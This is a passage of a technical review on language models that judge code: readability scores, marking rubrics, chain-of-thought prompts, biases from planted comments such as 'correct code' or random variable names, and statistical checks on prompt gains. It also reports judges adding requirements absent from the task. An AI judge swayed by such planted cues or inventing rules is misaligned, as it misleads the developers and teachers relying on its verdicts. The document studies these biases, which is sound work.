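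| Buse, 100 | 0.206 | 0.324 | 0.751 | 0.674 |
| Scalabrino, 200 | 0.489 | 0.466 | 0.519 | 0.560 |
| Dorn, 360 | 0.521 | 0.483 | 0.470 | 0.552 |
| Schnappinger, 304 | 0.646 | 0.537 | 0.606 | 0.633 |
| JetBrains, 119 | 0.604 | 0.530 | 0.324 | 0.540 |
| Average | 0.537 | 0.513 | 0.528 | 0.638 |

On average, GPT-6.1 Sol barely beat the formula from 2011 and scored below the new one. Most of its gap with the new formula comes from one dataset, Buse, whose snippets are only three statements long. Without Buse, GPT-6.1 Sol averages 0.604 and the new formula 0.631. The comparison also favored the new formula, because Wang and Barr chose its 11 features using all six datasets and fitted its weights to human ratings, while the judges saw no rated code.

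A judge can find a snippet's faults and still give it the wrong score, as happened with one Buse snippet. The 121 raters gave it an average of 2.6 out of 5, near the bottom of the dataset. GPT-6.1 Sol criticised a one-letter variable name, unexplained numbers and true-or-false arguments, and a very long last line, but gave the snippet 18 out of 20, near the top of its own range for the dataset. More reasoning would probably not have helped, because the judge had already identified the main problems but gave them much less weight than the raters did.

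The judges did much better when comparing two versions of the same code. Wang and Barr took 200 classes from well-maintained projects and made each one harder to read in up to 13 ways, such as removing comments or inserting unrelated code. GPT-6.1 Sol scored the altered version lower in 95.5% of the Java cases and 92.7% of the Python ones, slightly more often than the new formula did. A judge that can't reliably pick the more readable of two unrelated programs may therefore still detect edits that make a program harder to read.

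### Vegetables for variable names

Simões and Venson (2025), in *Measuring how changes in code readability attributes affect code quality evaluation*, examined which code changes affect a model's readability scores. Nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Pro, scored 12 Java classes from 0 to 100, ten times each, always with the same zero-shot prompt. The researchers then made three altered versions of the classes: one with the comments removed, one with violations of good coding practice fixed, and one with variables and methods renamed after vegetables and spices.

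They compared the scores with those of Scalabrino's readability model and with the results of SonarQube, a widely used tool that checks code against fixed rules. SonarQube's results didn't change with the vegetable names, and every class kept its top grade for maintainability. For one class from Java's standard library, the score from Scalabrino's model fell by 0.7%, while GPT-4o's fell by 28% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's by 78%.

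Wang and Barr's experiment supports the same conclusion. When they shortened or replaced names in Java code, GPT-6.1 Sol lowered its score in 99% of cases, while Scalabrino's model did so in only 24%. Fixed rules can check a name's length, but they don't check whether the name fits what the code does.

Removing the comments had a weaker effect. Across the 108 combinations of model and class, 38 scores fell, nine rose and the rest stayed the same. GPT-4o changed its score for only one class. Nobody asked developers to rate the altered versions, so it is unclear whether the judges' scores should have depended so much more on names than on comments. The experiment also used a single prompt, so it can't show whether reasoning or examples would make the judges more sensitive.

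### Asking for reasons when marking students

Students' programs usually come with stated criteria, and teachers have marked earlier programs, so a marking prompt can easily include a rubric and scored examples and ask for reasoning.

In *CodEv*, Tseng, Huang and colleagues (2025) had four models mark C programs from an introductory course. They used programs from 30 students for each of three problems, including finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Teaching assistants had already marked the programs out of 100. The published prompt allots 80 points to correct output, 10 to readability and 10 to functionality.

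The zero-shot prompt asked for a total score and feedback. The chain-of-thought prompt first asked for a score and a reason for each criterion, and then for feedback and the total. Each model marked every program ten times with each prompt, and the researchers kept its most frequent score. These are the average distances from the teaching assistants' marks, in points out of 100:

| Model | Zero-shot | Chain of thought |
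|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.22 | 12.66 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 20.61 | 12.32 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6.30 | 6.50 |
| GPT-4o | 6.30 | 6.48 |

The two small models improved by about 5 and 8 points, and the two large ones did not improve. Tong and Zhang had found a similar pattern with correctness, where a written analysis helped weaker judges most. But the chain-of-thought prompt here also made the model divide the mark among the three criteria. Scoring each criterion before adding up the total might by itself help a small model that would otherwise guess the total. The judges also saw how each program had performed on test data, and 80 points depended on the output, so a capable model could get much of the mark right without tracing the code.

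Marking each program ten times made the scores steady but not accurate. Gemma 2 9B's repeated marks agreed with one another almost perfectly, with a reliability of 0.998 out of 1, but its final marks were still 12 points off. Tseng and colleagues also noticed that the models sometimes added requirements that weren't in the problem. If students only had to check that a number was greater than one, a model might criticise a program for not checking that it was an integer. Jin and Chen found that models also added requirements when judging correctness.

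*StepGrade* (Akyash, Azar and Kamali, 2025) reports gains for a large model, GPT-4. The study used 30 Python programs by students, each for a different assignment, from reversing a string to solving a Sudoku. A human marked each program out of 10 for functionality, code quality and efficiency. StepGrade calls the model once for each criterion, with a different list of steps each time. For code quality, the model examines the names, comments and organisation, then checks for good practice, considers how easy the code would be to maintain, suggests improvements and gives a mark. It also sees the evaluation from the previous call.

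The table gives the average error across all 30 programs, in points out of 10, calculated from the individual marks in the paper. The last column shows the error from giving every program an 8.

| Criterion | Ordinary prompt | StepGrade | Always 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionality | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.65 |
| Code quality | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| Efficiency | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.63 |

StepGrade did better than the ordinary prompt on all three criteria. (The paper's own summary shows it slightly behind on the efficiency of advanced programs, with an error of 0.58 against 0.54. The individual marks for those programs give 0.72 for the ordinary prompt, so the printed 0.54 seems to be a mistake.)

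However, nearly all the human marks were between 7 and 10, so small errors were easy to achieve. GPT-4 with the ordinary prompt was no better than giving every program an 8 on functionality and efficiency, and clearly worse on code quality. StepGrade was better than giving every program an 8 on all criteria, but by only 0.06 points on code quality. With 30 programs, a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

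The comparison also does not isolate the effect of reasoning, because StepGrade adds a checklist for each criterion, separate calls and the results of earlier steps as well as written analysis. In the CodEv experiment, where the two prompts could contain the same criteria, the large models gained nothing from reasoning. The checklists may therefore account for part of StepGrade's gain.

### Rubrics written for one question

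A checklist can be much more specific than "examine the names and comments". For the task of returning the second-largest distinct number, a teacher might write:

```
Removes repeated numbers              1 mark
Sorts the remaining numbers           1 mark
Returns the second-largest of them    1 mark
```

With this rubric, `sorted(nums)[-2]` gets two marks out of three. The first line points the judge to the missing step, which a judge told only to think step by step might never consider. But a correct program that finds the number with a loop instead of sorting would lose a mark, unless the rubric also allows that solution.

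*Rubric Is All You Need* (Pathak, Nakka and colleagues, 2025) tested such rubrics on two sets of Java programs. The first set has 80 students' answers to a university exam question that required seven methods and was worth 35 marks. The rubric breaks each method into steps worth one or two marks each. For example, a method that reads cricket players from a file has nine steps, including skipping the header line and closing the file. The second set has 150 submissions to 25 problems on a practice website, six for each problem. Its rubrics list several possible solutions, each with its own steps. Two final-year students used the rubrics to agree on marks for both sets.

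The table shows how well different judges' scores correlated with these marks. The general rubrics used the same criteria for every question. The rows marked "several models" combine the scores of a group of models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

| Judge | Exam question | Practice problems |
|---|---|---|
| CodeJudge, no rubric | 0.717 | 0.423 |
| General rubric with five criteria | 0.844 | 0.470 |
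| General rubric, several models | 0.904 | 0.562 |
| Rubric for the question, several models | 0.900 | 0.825 |
| Rubric for the question, one OpenAI model | 0.912 | not tested |
| The same rubric, one point at a time | 0.742 | not tested |

Using the question's own rubric raised the correlation from 0.562 to 0.825 on the practice problems but made no difference on the exam question. Pathak and colleagues suggest a plausible reason. The judges that combined several models also received a model solution. Exam answers tended to resemble it because students were filling in a template, so it could provide much the same guidance as the rubric. Students' solutions to the practice problems varied more, which made a single model solution less useful.

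Some of the gains have simpler explanations. CodeJudge gives only a yes or no, so in this test it gave each method either full marks or none. A program with one small mistake could get three marks out of four from the human markers and zero from CodeJudge. On the practice problems, the specific rubric also came with an extra call in which GPT-4o identified which listed solutions the student had attempted.

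The judge and the human markers used the same rubric. Teachers want this, but it means the correlation measures how well the judge follows the rubric, whether or not the rubric is good. In CoReEval, the criteria came from a different source, and adding them did not reduce the overall error.

The rubric worked without chain of thought. In the published prompts for following the complete rubric, each point's mark comes before the feedback on it. CodeJudge agreed less well with the markers, although it writes a full analysis first. Dividing the answer into points seems to have provided some of the structure that written reasoning otherwise provides, but the comparison is uneven because CodeJudge's marks are all-or-nothing.

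Dividing the work further made the marks less accurate. In one version, the judge was given one rubric point per call and had to answer yes or no. Its totals were on average 11.5 marks out of 35 too low, even though it was instructed to mark liberally. With the whole rubric in one call, the OpenAI model's totals were about 3 marks too high. A judge that is given only one requirement at a time tends to reject anything short of a complete match, much as some judges of correctness became stricter when they had to explain or fix the code.

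### Rubric or examples?

Only one of these experiments, *Examining LLM Prompting Strategies for Automatic Evaluation of Learner-Created Computational Artifacts* (Tian, Mannekote and colleagues, 2024), varied rubrics and examples separately. It used GPT-4 to mark parts of 75 chatbots, most of them built by middle-school students at a summer camp. The students had filled in the phrases that each chatbot should recognise and the replies it should give, rather than writing ordinary code, and GPT-4 read the resulting project files.

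The rubric had a scale from 1 to 4 for each part of the chatbot. The examples were four marked pieces of student work, one for each score, with the human marker's reasons. Weighted kappa measures agreement, counting large gaps between two scores more than small ones.

| Part of the chatbot | Neither | Rubric | Examples | Both | Two humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greeting | 0.325 | 0.623 | 0.698 | 0.645 | 0.820 |
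| Reply when it doesn't understand | 0.252 | 0.750 | 0.781 | 0.797 | 0.984 |
| Follow-up questions | 0.154 | 0.244 | 0.230 | 0.388 | 0.805 |
| Phrases to recognise | 0.168 | 0.325 | 0.409 | 0.479 | 0.808 |
| Replies in general | 0.083 | 0.105 | 0.158 | 0.094 | 0.715 |
| Average | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.83 |

On average, the rubric and the examples each more than doubled the agreement, but using both was only slightly better than using the examples alone. GPT-4 could apparently learn most of what was in the rubric from the examples, which makes sense because the human markers had used the rubric to score them and had written down their reasons.

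One chatbot greeting began "Hey, bro!" and offered a quiz that recommends games. The human marker gave it full marks because it made the chatbot's purpose clear. GPT-4 gave it 2 out of 4 without a rubric or examples, and criticized the informal language. The score rose to 3 with either the rubric or the examples, and to 4 with both. More reasoning alone would not have shown that informal language was acceptable at this summer camp.

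Neither addition helped much when the judge had to relate many parts of the chatbot to one another, as with the follow-up questions. Tian and colleagues suggest trying chain of thought for such cases but did not test it. It might help, as it can when a judge has to trace a program.

A rubric is also more practical because teachers can write one before any student has handed in work, whereas someone must mark several programs to produce scored examples. Rubrics may help human markers too. *Multilingual Code Evaluation with LLM as a Judge* (2026) attributes many of the conflicting human ratings of qualities such as readability and style to ambiguous guidelines.

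## Can reasoning or examples remove a judge's biases?

Code judges change their correctness verdicts when someone renames the variables or adds a comment, even if they reason before answering. These edits can reasonably affect a readability score, but they don't change whether the program is correct. Reasoning makes judges more consistent on general tasks, but it doesn't remove every bias. There is little evidence on whether solved examples reduce bias, and they can introduce biases of their own.

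### Changing something that should not matter

To test for a bias, researchers take a program with a known label, change something that has no effect on what it does, and have the judge assess both versions. For example, they might add a comment to the faulty function from earlier:

```
# correct code
def second_largest(nums):
    return sorted(nums)[-2]
```

Python ignores the comment, so the function still returns 5 for [5, 5, 3]. If a judge rejects the function without the comment but accepts it with the comment, the comment may have swayed the judge. Outside an experiment, a comment about the code's author can be weak evidence of whether the code is correct, since experts probably write fewer bugs. In these experiments it provides no such evidence, because researchers add the same comments to correct and wrong programs.

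A judge may also change its verdict when it receives exactly the same prompt twice. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, subtract this noise:

excess = share of verdicts changed by the cue − share changed by repeating the prompt

If the comment changes 20 of 100 verdicts and a plain repetition changes 8, the excess is 12 percentage points.

A comment can also make the judge more lenient or stricter across the board, so correct and wrong programs need separate figures.

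### Comments, names and unused functions

Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Judge Code by Its Cover*, ran this test on programs that people had submitted to beginner contests on the site AtCoder. They took 200 problems for each of five languages (C++, Python, Java, JavaScript and Go), with one correct and one wrong solution per problem. After deleting the original comments, they made six separate changes to each program:

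- a comment that reads "correct code"
- a comment that an expert wrote the code
- a comment that a beginner wrote it and that it may contain mistakes
- two or three comments that describe the code falsely
- new names for all variables, each made of 24 random letters
- an added function that the program never calls

The prompt instructed every judge to work through the program's logic and write down its reasoning before giving a verdict. The experiment can show that biases persist when judges reason first, but without a verdict-only condition for comparison, it can't show whether reasoning makes them larger or smaller.

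The table shows, for four of the judges, what percentage of the Python programs each accepted. The first number in each cell is for correct programs and the second is for wrong ones.

| Change | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7, 36.9 | 79.7, 36.5 | 64.2, 19.3 | 49.0, 16.5 |
| "Correct code" | 92.2, 49.0 | 88.1, 48.2 | 82.8, 34.7 | 83.3, 41.9 |
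| Expert author | 84.6, 39.2 | 81.3, 39.8 | 63.2, 18.7 | 46.2, 16.5 |
| Beginner author | 79.6, 29.0 | 76.0, 32.2 | 53.2, 13.2 | 49.5, 15.1 |
| False description | 60.5, 17.5 | 68.8, 23.5 | 48.7, 14.5 | 24.5, 7.0 |
| Random names | 87.3, 44.6 | 84.3, 48.2 | 73.0, 31.0 | 50.0, 18.1 |
| Unused function | 77.7, 32.8 | 81.6, 43.2 | 60.7, 19.8 | 44.4, 17.2 |

The comment "correct code" made all four judges more lenient, and false descriptions made them all stricter. Across the main judges and all five languages, false descriptions shifted accuracy by an average of 15.3 points, the beginner comment by 5.6, random names by 4.3 and one unused function by 3.1. The expert comment had no consistent effect. A shift of two or three points is about five programs in 200. Shifts that small could be noise, because Moon and colleagues did not subtract the changes that would occur from repeating the test alone.

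CodeLlama 34B had the most extreme reaction. When Python programs carried the comment "correct code", it accepted all of the correct ones and 98% of the wrong ones. It was already a poor judge, though, and accepted 79% of the wrong programs when they had no comment.

Larger models were not reliably more robust. False descriptions shifted accuracy by an average of 20.8 points for GPT-4o, 16.1 for GPT-4o mini, 19.1 for Llama 3.1 70B and 11.7 for Llama 3.1 8B. However, the 8B model's accuracy could not fall much, because it accepted only 12% of the correct Python programs before any change. With the false descriptions, it accepted 2%.

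These comments mostly move the judge's cut-off for accepting programs, as requests for explanations and fixes do. For GPT-4o on Python, c, which is higher when the judge is more lenient, rises from 0.35 to 0.70 with "correct code" and falls to −0.33 with false descriptions. Discernment, d′, changes much less, from 1.36 to 1.44 and 1.20 respectively. On an even mix of correct and wrong programs, GPT-4o's accuracy would be 73.9% without a comment and about 71.5% with either one. False descriptions make the judge reject another quarter of the correct programs, but a benchmark that reports only overall accuracy would show little change.

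### Longer names, more acceptance

Moon and colleagues also varied the length of the random names from 1 to 48 letters, with Gemini 2.0 Flash judging the Python programs. One-letter names made the judge slightly stricter. Names of two or more letters made it accept more programs, both correct and wrong, and the effect grew with length.

Moon and colleagues suggest that long names look sophisticated to the judge. But meaningless names also make a program harder to follow, so the judge may miss more faults. Under either explanation, the result is surprising because judges in the readability experiments gave lower scores to code with unsuitable names.

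Adding more unused functions had a similar effect. With eight of them, the programs were five to six times as long, and Gemini accepted 89.3% of the correct programs and 53.4% of the wrong ones. Adding only one unused function did not shift the judges' verdicts in a clear direction, perhaps because it also made some programs look incomplete or incoherent.

### Writing test cases first

A judge that checks a program against test cases should depend less on the program's comments. Moon and colleagues tried this with Gemini 2.0 Flash on the Python programs. In one call, the model saw only the task description and wrote at least three test cases, each an input with its expected output. In a second call, it received the program and the test cases and worked out in text, without running the code, whether the program would pass.

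The table compares this prompt with the ordinary reasoning prompt. As before, each cell shows the percentage of correct programs accepted, then the percentage of wrong programs accepted.

| Change | Reasoning only | Test cases first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.7, 36.5 | 63.8, 30.3 |
| "Correct code" | 88.1, 48.2 | 71.9, 37.0 |
| Expert author | 81.3, 39.8 | 67.5, 31.3 |
| Beginner author | 76.0, 32.2 | 63.3, 31.0 |
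| False description | 68.8, 23.5 | 60.5, 26.8 |
| Random names | 84.3, 48.2 | 69.5, 37.7 |
| Unused function | 81.6, 43.2 | 67.8, 35.4 |

The test cases removed about 70% of the effect of false descriptions. This makes sense because the model had decided on the expected outputs before it saw the comments. The comment "correct code" still raised the acceptance rate of correct programs by 8 points, as it had without test cases, but its effect on wrong programs fell from about 12 points to 7.

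The prompt also lowered the judge's accuracy on unchanged programs from 71.6% to 66.8%, mainly because the judge rejected more correct ones. Some of the expected outputs were probably wrong, which would make correct programs fail those tests. Actually running the tests would stop comments and names from affecting the outputs, but it would not correct wrong expected outputs.

### How a cue enters the reasoning

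A comment in the program is part of the prompt, so it can influence every word the model writes, including the steps of its reasoning. If x is the task and program, c the cue, r the written reasoning and v the verdict, then

P(v | x, c) = Σᵣ P(r | x, c) × P(v | r, x, c)

The cue appears in both factors, so it can change which reasoning the judge writes and which verdict the judge gives after that reasoning. Reasoning removes the bias only if it prevents both effects.

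The first version of *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (Moon, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) includes replies that show each route. One task asks how long N people need to travel through six cities in a row, using five means of transport with limited capacity. If m is the smallest capacity, the answer is N/m, rounded up, plus 4. The program rounded N/m up, subtracted 1 and added 5, which gives the same result, and the judge accepted it.

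The researchers then added false comments, including one that the code ignores the ship's departures. The judge listed the ship as a fault, although the program reads all five capacities. It also objected that the formula should add 4 instead of subtracting 1 and adding 5, although the two are equivalent. When the only comment was that a novice had written the code, the judge raised the same objection to the formula and again rejected the program.

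In the other task, the program had to calculate how many power strips are needed to provide a given number of sockets. It wrongly printed 0 in some cases where the answer is 1. Without a comment in the code, the judge found this fault and rejected the program. When the comment "correct code" was added, the judge noted that the output should logically be 1 but still accepted the program. When the variables had random names, the judge wrote in its reasoning that the program correctly outputs 0.

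These selected examples can't show how often each failure happens, but they do suggest what different remedies could achieve. CodeJudge's second call, which turns the analysis into a verdict, doesn't include the program. A comment could still bias the analysis, but it could affect the second call only through that analysis. Deleting comments before judging removes the cue, and in Jiang and colleagues' experiment it lowered accuracy by only about one point. Names are harder to neutralise because every variable needs some name.

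### Notes about the answers

A judge's prompt often contains information about where a program came from. *Bias in the Loop* tested how such information affects judges on the code generation, code repair and test generation pairs of CodeJudgeBench. The prompt included a note that described answer A favourably, for instance as "a refined revision edited for clarity and correctness", and answer B as the original draft. The experiment used eleven kinds of note and swapped the two answers so that A was correct half the time.

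All the judges had to write their own solution and an explanation before the verdict, and again no condition left the reasoning out. One of the notes is labeled "CoT", but it only tells the judge that answer A comes with step-by-step reasoning, so its effect is not evidence about asking the judge itself to reason.

The table shows how often two small judges chose the first answer in code generation, calculated from their accuracy with the answers in each order. A judge with no position preference would choose the first answer 50% of the time.

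| Note about the first answer | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, chose first | Accuracy | Qwen3-4B, chose first | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 52.6% | 46% | 71.5% |
| Confident, constructive tone | 92% | 50.5% | 55% | 71.6% |
| Refined revision | 85% | 51.9% | 56% | 71.1% |
| Follows an expert handbook | 77% | 51.0% | 50% | 71.7% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 71% | 52.7% | 52% | 72.1% |
| 90% of developers prefer its style | 56% | 52.7% | 43% | 68.6% |
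| Long and detailed | 29% | 51.2% | 39% | 68.9% |

Qwen2.5-Coder-3B barely beat guessing even without a note, so the notes had little judgment to override. Qwen3-4B could tell many of the programs apart, and the notes moved its choices by at most 10 points. The notes had a larger effect on hard pairs. On hard repairs, the "refined revision" note raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 43.0% to 61.6% when the first answer was right and lowered it from 54.5% to 36.7% when the second was right.

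These figures for Qwen3-4B cover only part of the benchmark, because the model gave a usable verdict in only 44% of cases. It often kept writing until it reached its length limit. The study also reports results for a GPT model, but all 33 of that model's shifts in overall accuracy are identical to Qwen3-4B's to two decimal places. Two separate experiments are very unlikely to produce that, so the GPT results can't count as independent evidence.

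The experiment also measured how often a judge gives the same verdict when it receives the same prompt again. Without a note, Qwen3-4B repeated its verdict for 83.6% of the generation pairs, 91.4% of the repairs and 70.6% of the tests. The rates for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B were 58.6%, 65.8% and 50.4%. Choosing at random between two verdicts would give 50%.

The note about a confident tone raised Qwen2.5-Coder-3B's consistency on generation to 86.1%, but this is not evidence of better judgment. A judge that ignored the programs and chose at random, picking the first answer 92% of the time, would repeat its choice in about 85% of cases.

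This noise also makes single examples hard to interpret. In one published pair of replies, Qwen3-4B first rejected a correct program because the program took a shortcut that might miss the best solution. With the note about step-by-step reasoning, the model called the same shortcut correct and chose the program. The note may have swayed its reasoning, but about one in six of the model's verdicts on generation pairs changed without any note.

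### Biases that reasoning did reduce

Jayarao and colleagues compared Qwen3-4B with thinking off and on, which neither code study did, though they used pairs from RewardBench. They added cues to the prompts and measured how often the model kept its verdict. The results below are again for the reasoning category, which is mostly code.

| Change | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Claim that 90% of people prefer one answer | 84.5% | 95.5% |
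| Name of the supposed writer, such as ChatGPT | 86.5% | 96.6% |
| Social group of the supposed writer | 84.0% | 95.6% |
| Sentence about volunteering at an animal shelter | 84.4% | 96.6% |
| Longer version of the worse answer | 88.3% | 95.1% |

Thinking made the judge more stable against every cue in this category. But the figures include verdicts that would have changed if the same prompt had been repeated. With thinking off, the sentence about the animal shelter changed as many verdicts as the claim about a 90% majority, so much of the instability may have been general rather than a response to any particular cue.

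Thinking also gave less protection against bias on difficult chat questions. Lengthening the worse answer still changed 28% of the verdicts with thinking on, compared with 41% with it off. Naming a supposed writer changed slightly more verdicts with thinking than without.

*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) found that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini were less susceptible to several biases than models without reasoning, although judges in general were still biased by an answer's length and position. The models also differ in other ways, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning. Position bias has also weakened in newer models. In the experiment by Lukassen and colleagues, LLM judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, hardly changed their verdicts when two answers swapped places. All of these judges wrote a short explanation before giving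 their verdict.

Evidence is mixed on whether reasoning reduces self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own answers. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used mathematics and general knowledge questions to test how often judges favoured their own answer when it was the wrong one. They did so most often without reasoning, less often with chain of thought, and least often when the judge was a model trained to reason at length. But in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026), chain of thought reduced self-preference in some cases and seemed to increase it in Qwen models.

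### Can solved examples help?

None of these experiments tested whether solved examples protect a code judge from misleading comments or names. The best evidence that examples can reduce a bias comes from judging chatbot answers. Zheng and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-4 kept the same verdict when the two answers were swapped in 65.0% of cases without examples, and in 77.5% with three solved examples, one for each possible verdict. But more consistent verdicts are not necessarily more accurate, and the examples' order and mix of verdicts can introduce new biases.

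The few-shot examples for a code judge could include a wrong program with the comment "correct code" and a correct program with a comment suggesting that a beginner wrote it, each with the right verdict. These examples might teach the judge to ignore such comments. They might equally teach it to distrust any program with a "correct code" comment, and it would then reject correct programs that have one.

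## How can one tell whether a new prompt improved the judge?

A new prompt has improved a judge if, with the same programs and nothing else changed, the judge gets more verdicts right than it did with the old prompt, by more than chance would explain. When the labels come from tests, a short calculation can check whether chance could explain the difference. Human labels are harder to use because the result also depends on who rated the programs and how the researchers combined the ratings.

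### Two prompts on the same programs

Suppose a team has 400 programs with labels from tests. With the old prompt, the judge is right on 260 of them (65%), and with the new one on 276 (69%). The team then sorts the programs by which prompt led to the right verdict:

| | New prompt right | New prompt wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old prompt right | 224 | 36 |
| Old prompt wrong | 52 | 88 |

The 224 programs that the judge got right both times, and the 88 it got wrong both times, carry no information about which prompt is better. Only the other programs do. There happen to be 88 of these as well, of which the new prompt wins 52 and the old one 36. If the prompts were equally good, each would win about half, like heads and tails. McNemar's test measures how far the split is from even:

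χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

Here b and c are the two numbers of wins. Subtracting 1 is a small correction for the fact that counts are whole numbers. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses this version to compare two ways of scoring the same sentence pairs. In the example,

χ² = (16 − 1)² / 88 = 225 / 88 ≈ 2.6

If the two prompts were equally good, the statistic would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time, and researchers usually use that value as the threshold. A value of 2.6 is below it, and a fair coin would produce a split at least this uneven about 11% of the time. The four-point gain may be real, but these data don't establish it. The 95% interval for the gain runs from about −0.6 to 8.6 points.

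*Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026), which compares prompts on the same 164 coding problems, leaves out the correction. Leaving it out here would give 2.9 and the same conclusion. When the prompts disagree on only a few items, it is better to calculate the coin-toss probability exactly, as *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) does for three prompts that classify documents. For example, winning 8 of 10 disagreements is weak evidence that a prompt is better, because a fair coin gives a split at least that uneven about 11% of the time.

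The test depends on how often the two prompts disagree, as well as on their accuracies. If they had disagreed on only 40 programs, with the new prompt right on 28 and the old one right on 12, the accuracies would still be 65% and 69%, but the statistic would be 5.6 and the gain would pass the test. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends analysing the differences question by question instead of comparing averages. At the original rate of disagreement, a team would need about 1,100 programs to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of four points.

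These calculations assume that the programs are independent. If the 400 programs are five solutions to each of 80 tasks, a judge that misreads one task description may get all five wrong, so the set contains less information than 400 independent programs would. The 900 programs in USACO-Judge, for example, come from only 39 problems. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions to handle a similar problem. For a code judge, that means drawing whole tasks at random, with repeats allowed, recalculating the gain, and doing this a few thousand times to see how much the gain varies.

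It also helps to count wins separately for correct and wrong programs, because a prompt that only makes the judge stricter will win on the wrong programs and lose on the correct ones.

### What has to stay the same

A fair comparison changes only the prompt. Both prompts must use the same temperature, reasoning effort and dated version of the model, since a provider can update the model behind a name. If the prompts contain solved examples, the comparison should change either the examples or the instructions, not both. CodeJudge-Eval changed both when it added reasoning.

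A new prompt can appear more accurate just because of how the parser handles replies without a usable verdict. If the prompt produces 276 right verdicts, 104 wrong ones and 20 replies without a usable verdict, dropping those 20 raises its accuracy from 69% to 72.6%. The dropped programs may also be the hardest ones. Crupi and colleagues reported unusable replies separately, and two of them checked every extracted verdict by hand.

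A judge can give different verdicts on the same item even when the prompt and settings stay the same. In *Bias in the Loop*, Qwen3-4B repeated its verdict on only 83.6% of code generation pairs. At that rate, two runs of a single prompt would disagree on about 66 of 400 items. When two prompts are compared, such changes favour neither, but they add disagreements that can hide a real gain. Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't always help. In *Evaluating Generated Commit Messages with Large Language Models* (Zeng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 scored the same items three times, and its scores varied about as much at temperature 0 as at temperature 1.

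Averaging several runs per prompt makes the comparison less noisy. For a benchmark of 164 questions, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) puts the standard error of a paired comparison at about 4 points with single answers and 1 to 2 points with averaging. A team can also compare the old prompt with itself to see how large an apparent gain can arise by chance.

### Choosing among many prompts

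Developers usually try several new prompts. If five are no better than the old one and the comparisons are independent, the chance that at least one passes a 5% test is about 23%. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* uses the Holm–Bonferroni correction. For five comparisons, this compares the smallest p-value with 5%/5, the next with 5%/4, and so on, stopping at the first that fails. The correction can matter a great deal. In *evalci*, Chandrahas (2026) reanalysed a ranking of nine language models on a general knowledge test. After correction for all 36 pairs, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant.

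The winning prompt's score is also too high on the data used to choose it. If 16 prompts were equally good and any two disagreed as often as in the example, the best would appear about three points better than the average by luck. The usual remedy is to choose the prompt using some of the labelled programs and test it once on the rest. The old prompt needs as much tuning as the new one, because an untuned baseline is easy to beat.

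### Prompts for judging commit messages

Zeng and colleagues used one set of human labels to compare 32 configurations for judging commit messages, the notes developers attach to code changes. Six experienced developers scored 400 messages from 0 to 4 on how well each described what had changed and how well it explained why. Four models then scored the same messages with four prompts, rating the two qualities either in one reply or separately.

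The table shows Spearman correlations with the average human score when the model rated both qualities together. The first number in each cell is for "what" and the second for "why".

| Judge | Zero-shot | Chain of thought | Few-shot | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.66, 0.64 | 0.65, 0.78 | 0.63, 0.68 | 0.65, 0.78 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.59, 0.70 | 0.60, 0.72 | 0.63, 0.75 | 0.60, 0.74 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61, 0.66 | 0.56, 0.74 | 0.62, 0.68 | 0.57, 0.71 |
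| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.63, 0.56 | 0.61, 0.60 | 0.61, 0.62 | 0.59, 0.67 |

(The paper labels the combined prompt "Zero-shot+CoT" in its table, but GPT-4's figures match those that the text gives for few-shot and chain of thought together.)

Chain of thought improved the "why" scores of all four models. GPT-4's gain of 0.14 is well beyond sampling error for 400 messages. QwQ-32B, a thinking model, gained only 0.02. On "what", chain of thought made little difference to three models and lowered Llama's correlation by 0.05.

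Zeng and colleagues chose GPT-4 with both chain-of-thought and few-shot prompting as the best configuration, although chain of thought alone had the same correlations. They chose it using the same 400 messages whose results they report. Luck probably played only a small part here, since the configuration again had correlations of 0.65 and 0.78 on 400 model-written messages for the same code changes.

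### A human scored the same way

Zeng and colleagues describe this judge as close to human level because its correlations are about as high as those between pairs of developers, which ranged from 0.62 to 0.73 on "what". But they compared GPT-4 with the average of six people, and each developer with only one other person at a time. It is easier to correlate highly with an average because individual errors partly cancel out.

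Suppose each rater's score is an item's true quality plus a random error that varies as much as the quality does. Two raters' scores then have a correlation of 0.50. A judge exactly as good as one rater has a correlation of 0.65 with the average of six raters, so it appears better than a human when that figure is compared with 0.50. The fair comparison is with the correlation between one rater and the average of the other five, which is also 0.65.

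In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, He and colleagues made this fairer comparison for commit messages, code summaries and readability. They held out each rater in turn and paired that rater's scores with the median of the others. From all these pairs they calculated a single Krippendorff's alpha, the matched human baseline:

gap = α(held-out rater, median of the other raters) − α(judge, median of all raters)

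A positive gap means the held-out humans agreed better with the panel. The researchers resampled the items 2,000 times to see whether a gap could be due to chance.

They also grouped the items by how well the raters agreed. A commit message is in the high-agreement group if all six developers gave it the same score, the partial group if their scores spanned one point, and the low group if they spanned two or more. The nine readability raters almost never all agree, so their high group requires only that at least five match the median.

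These are the results for GPT-4 with few-shot examples and chain of thought on commit messages:

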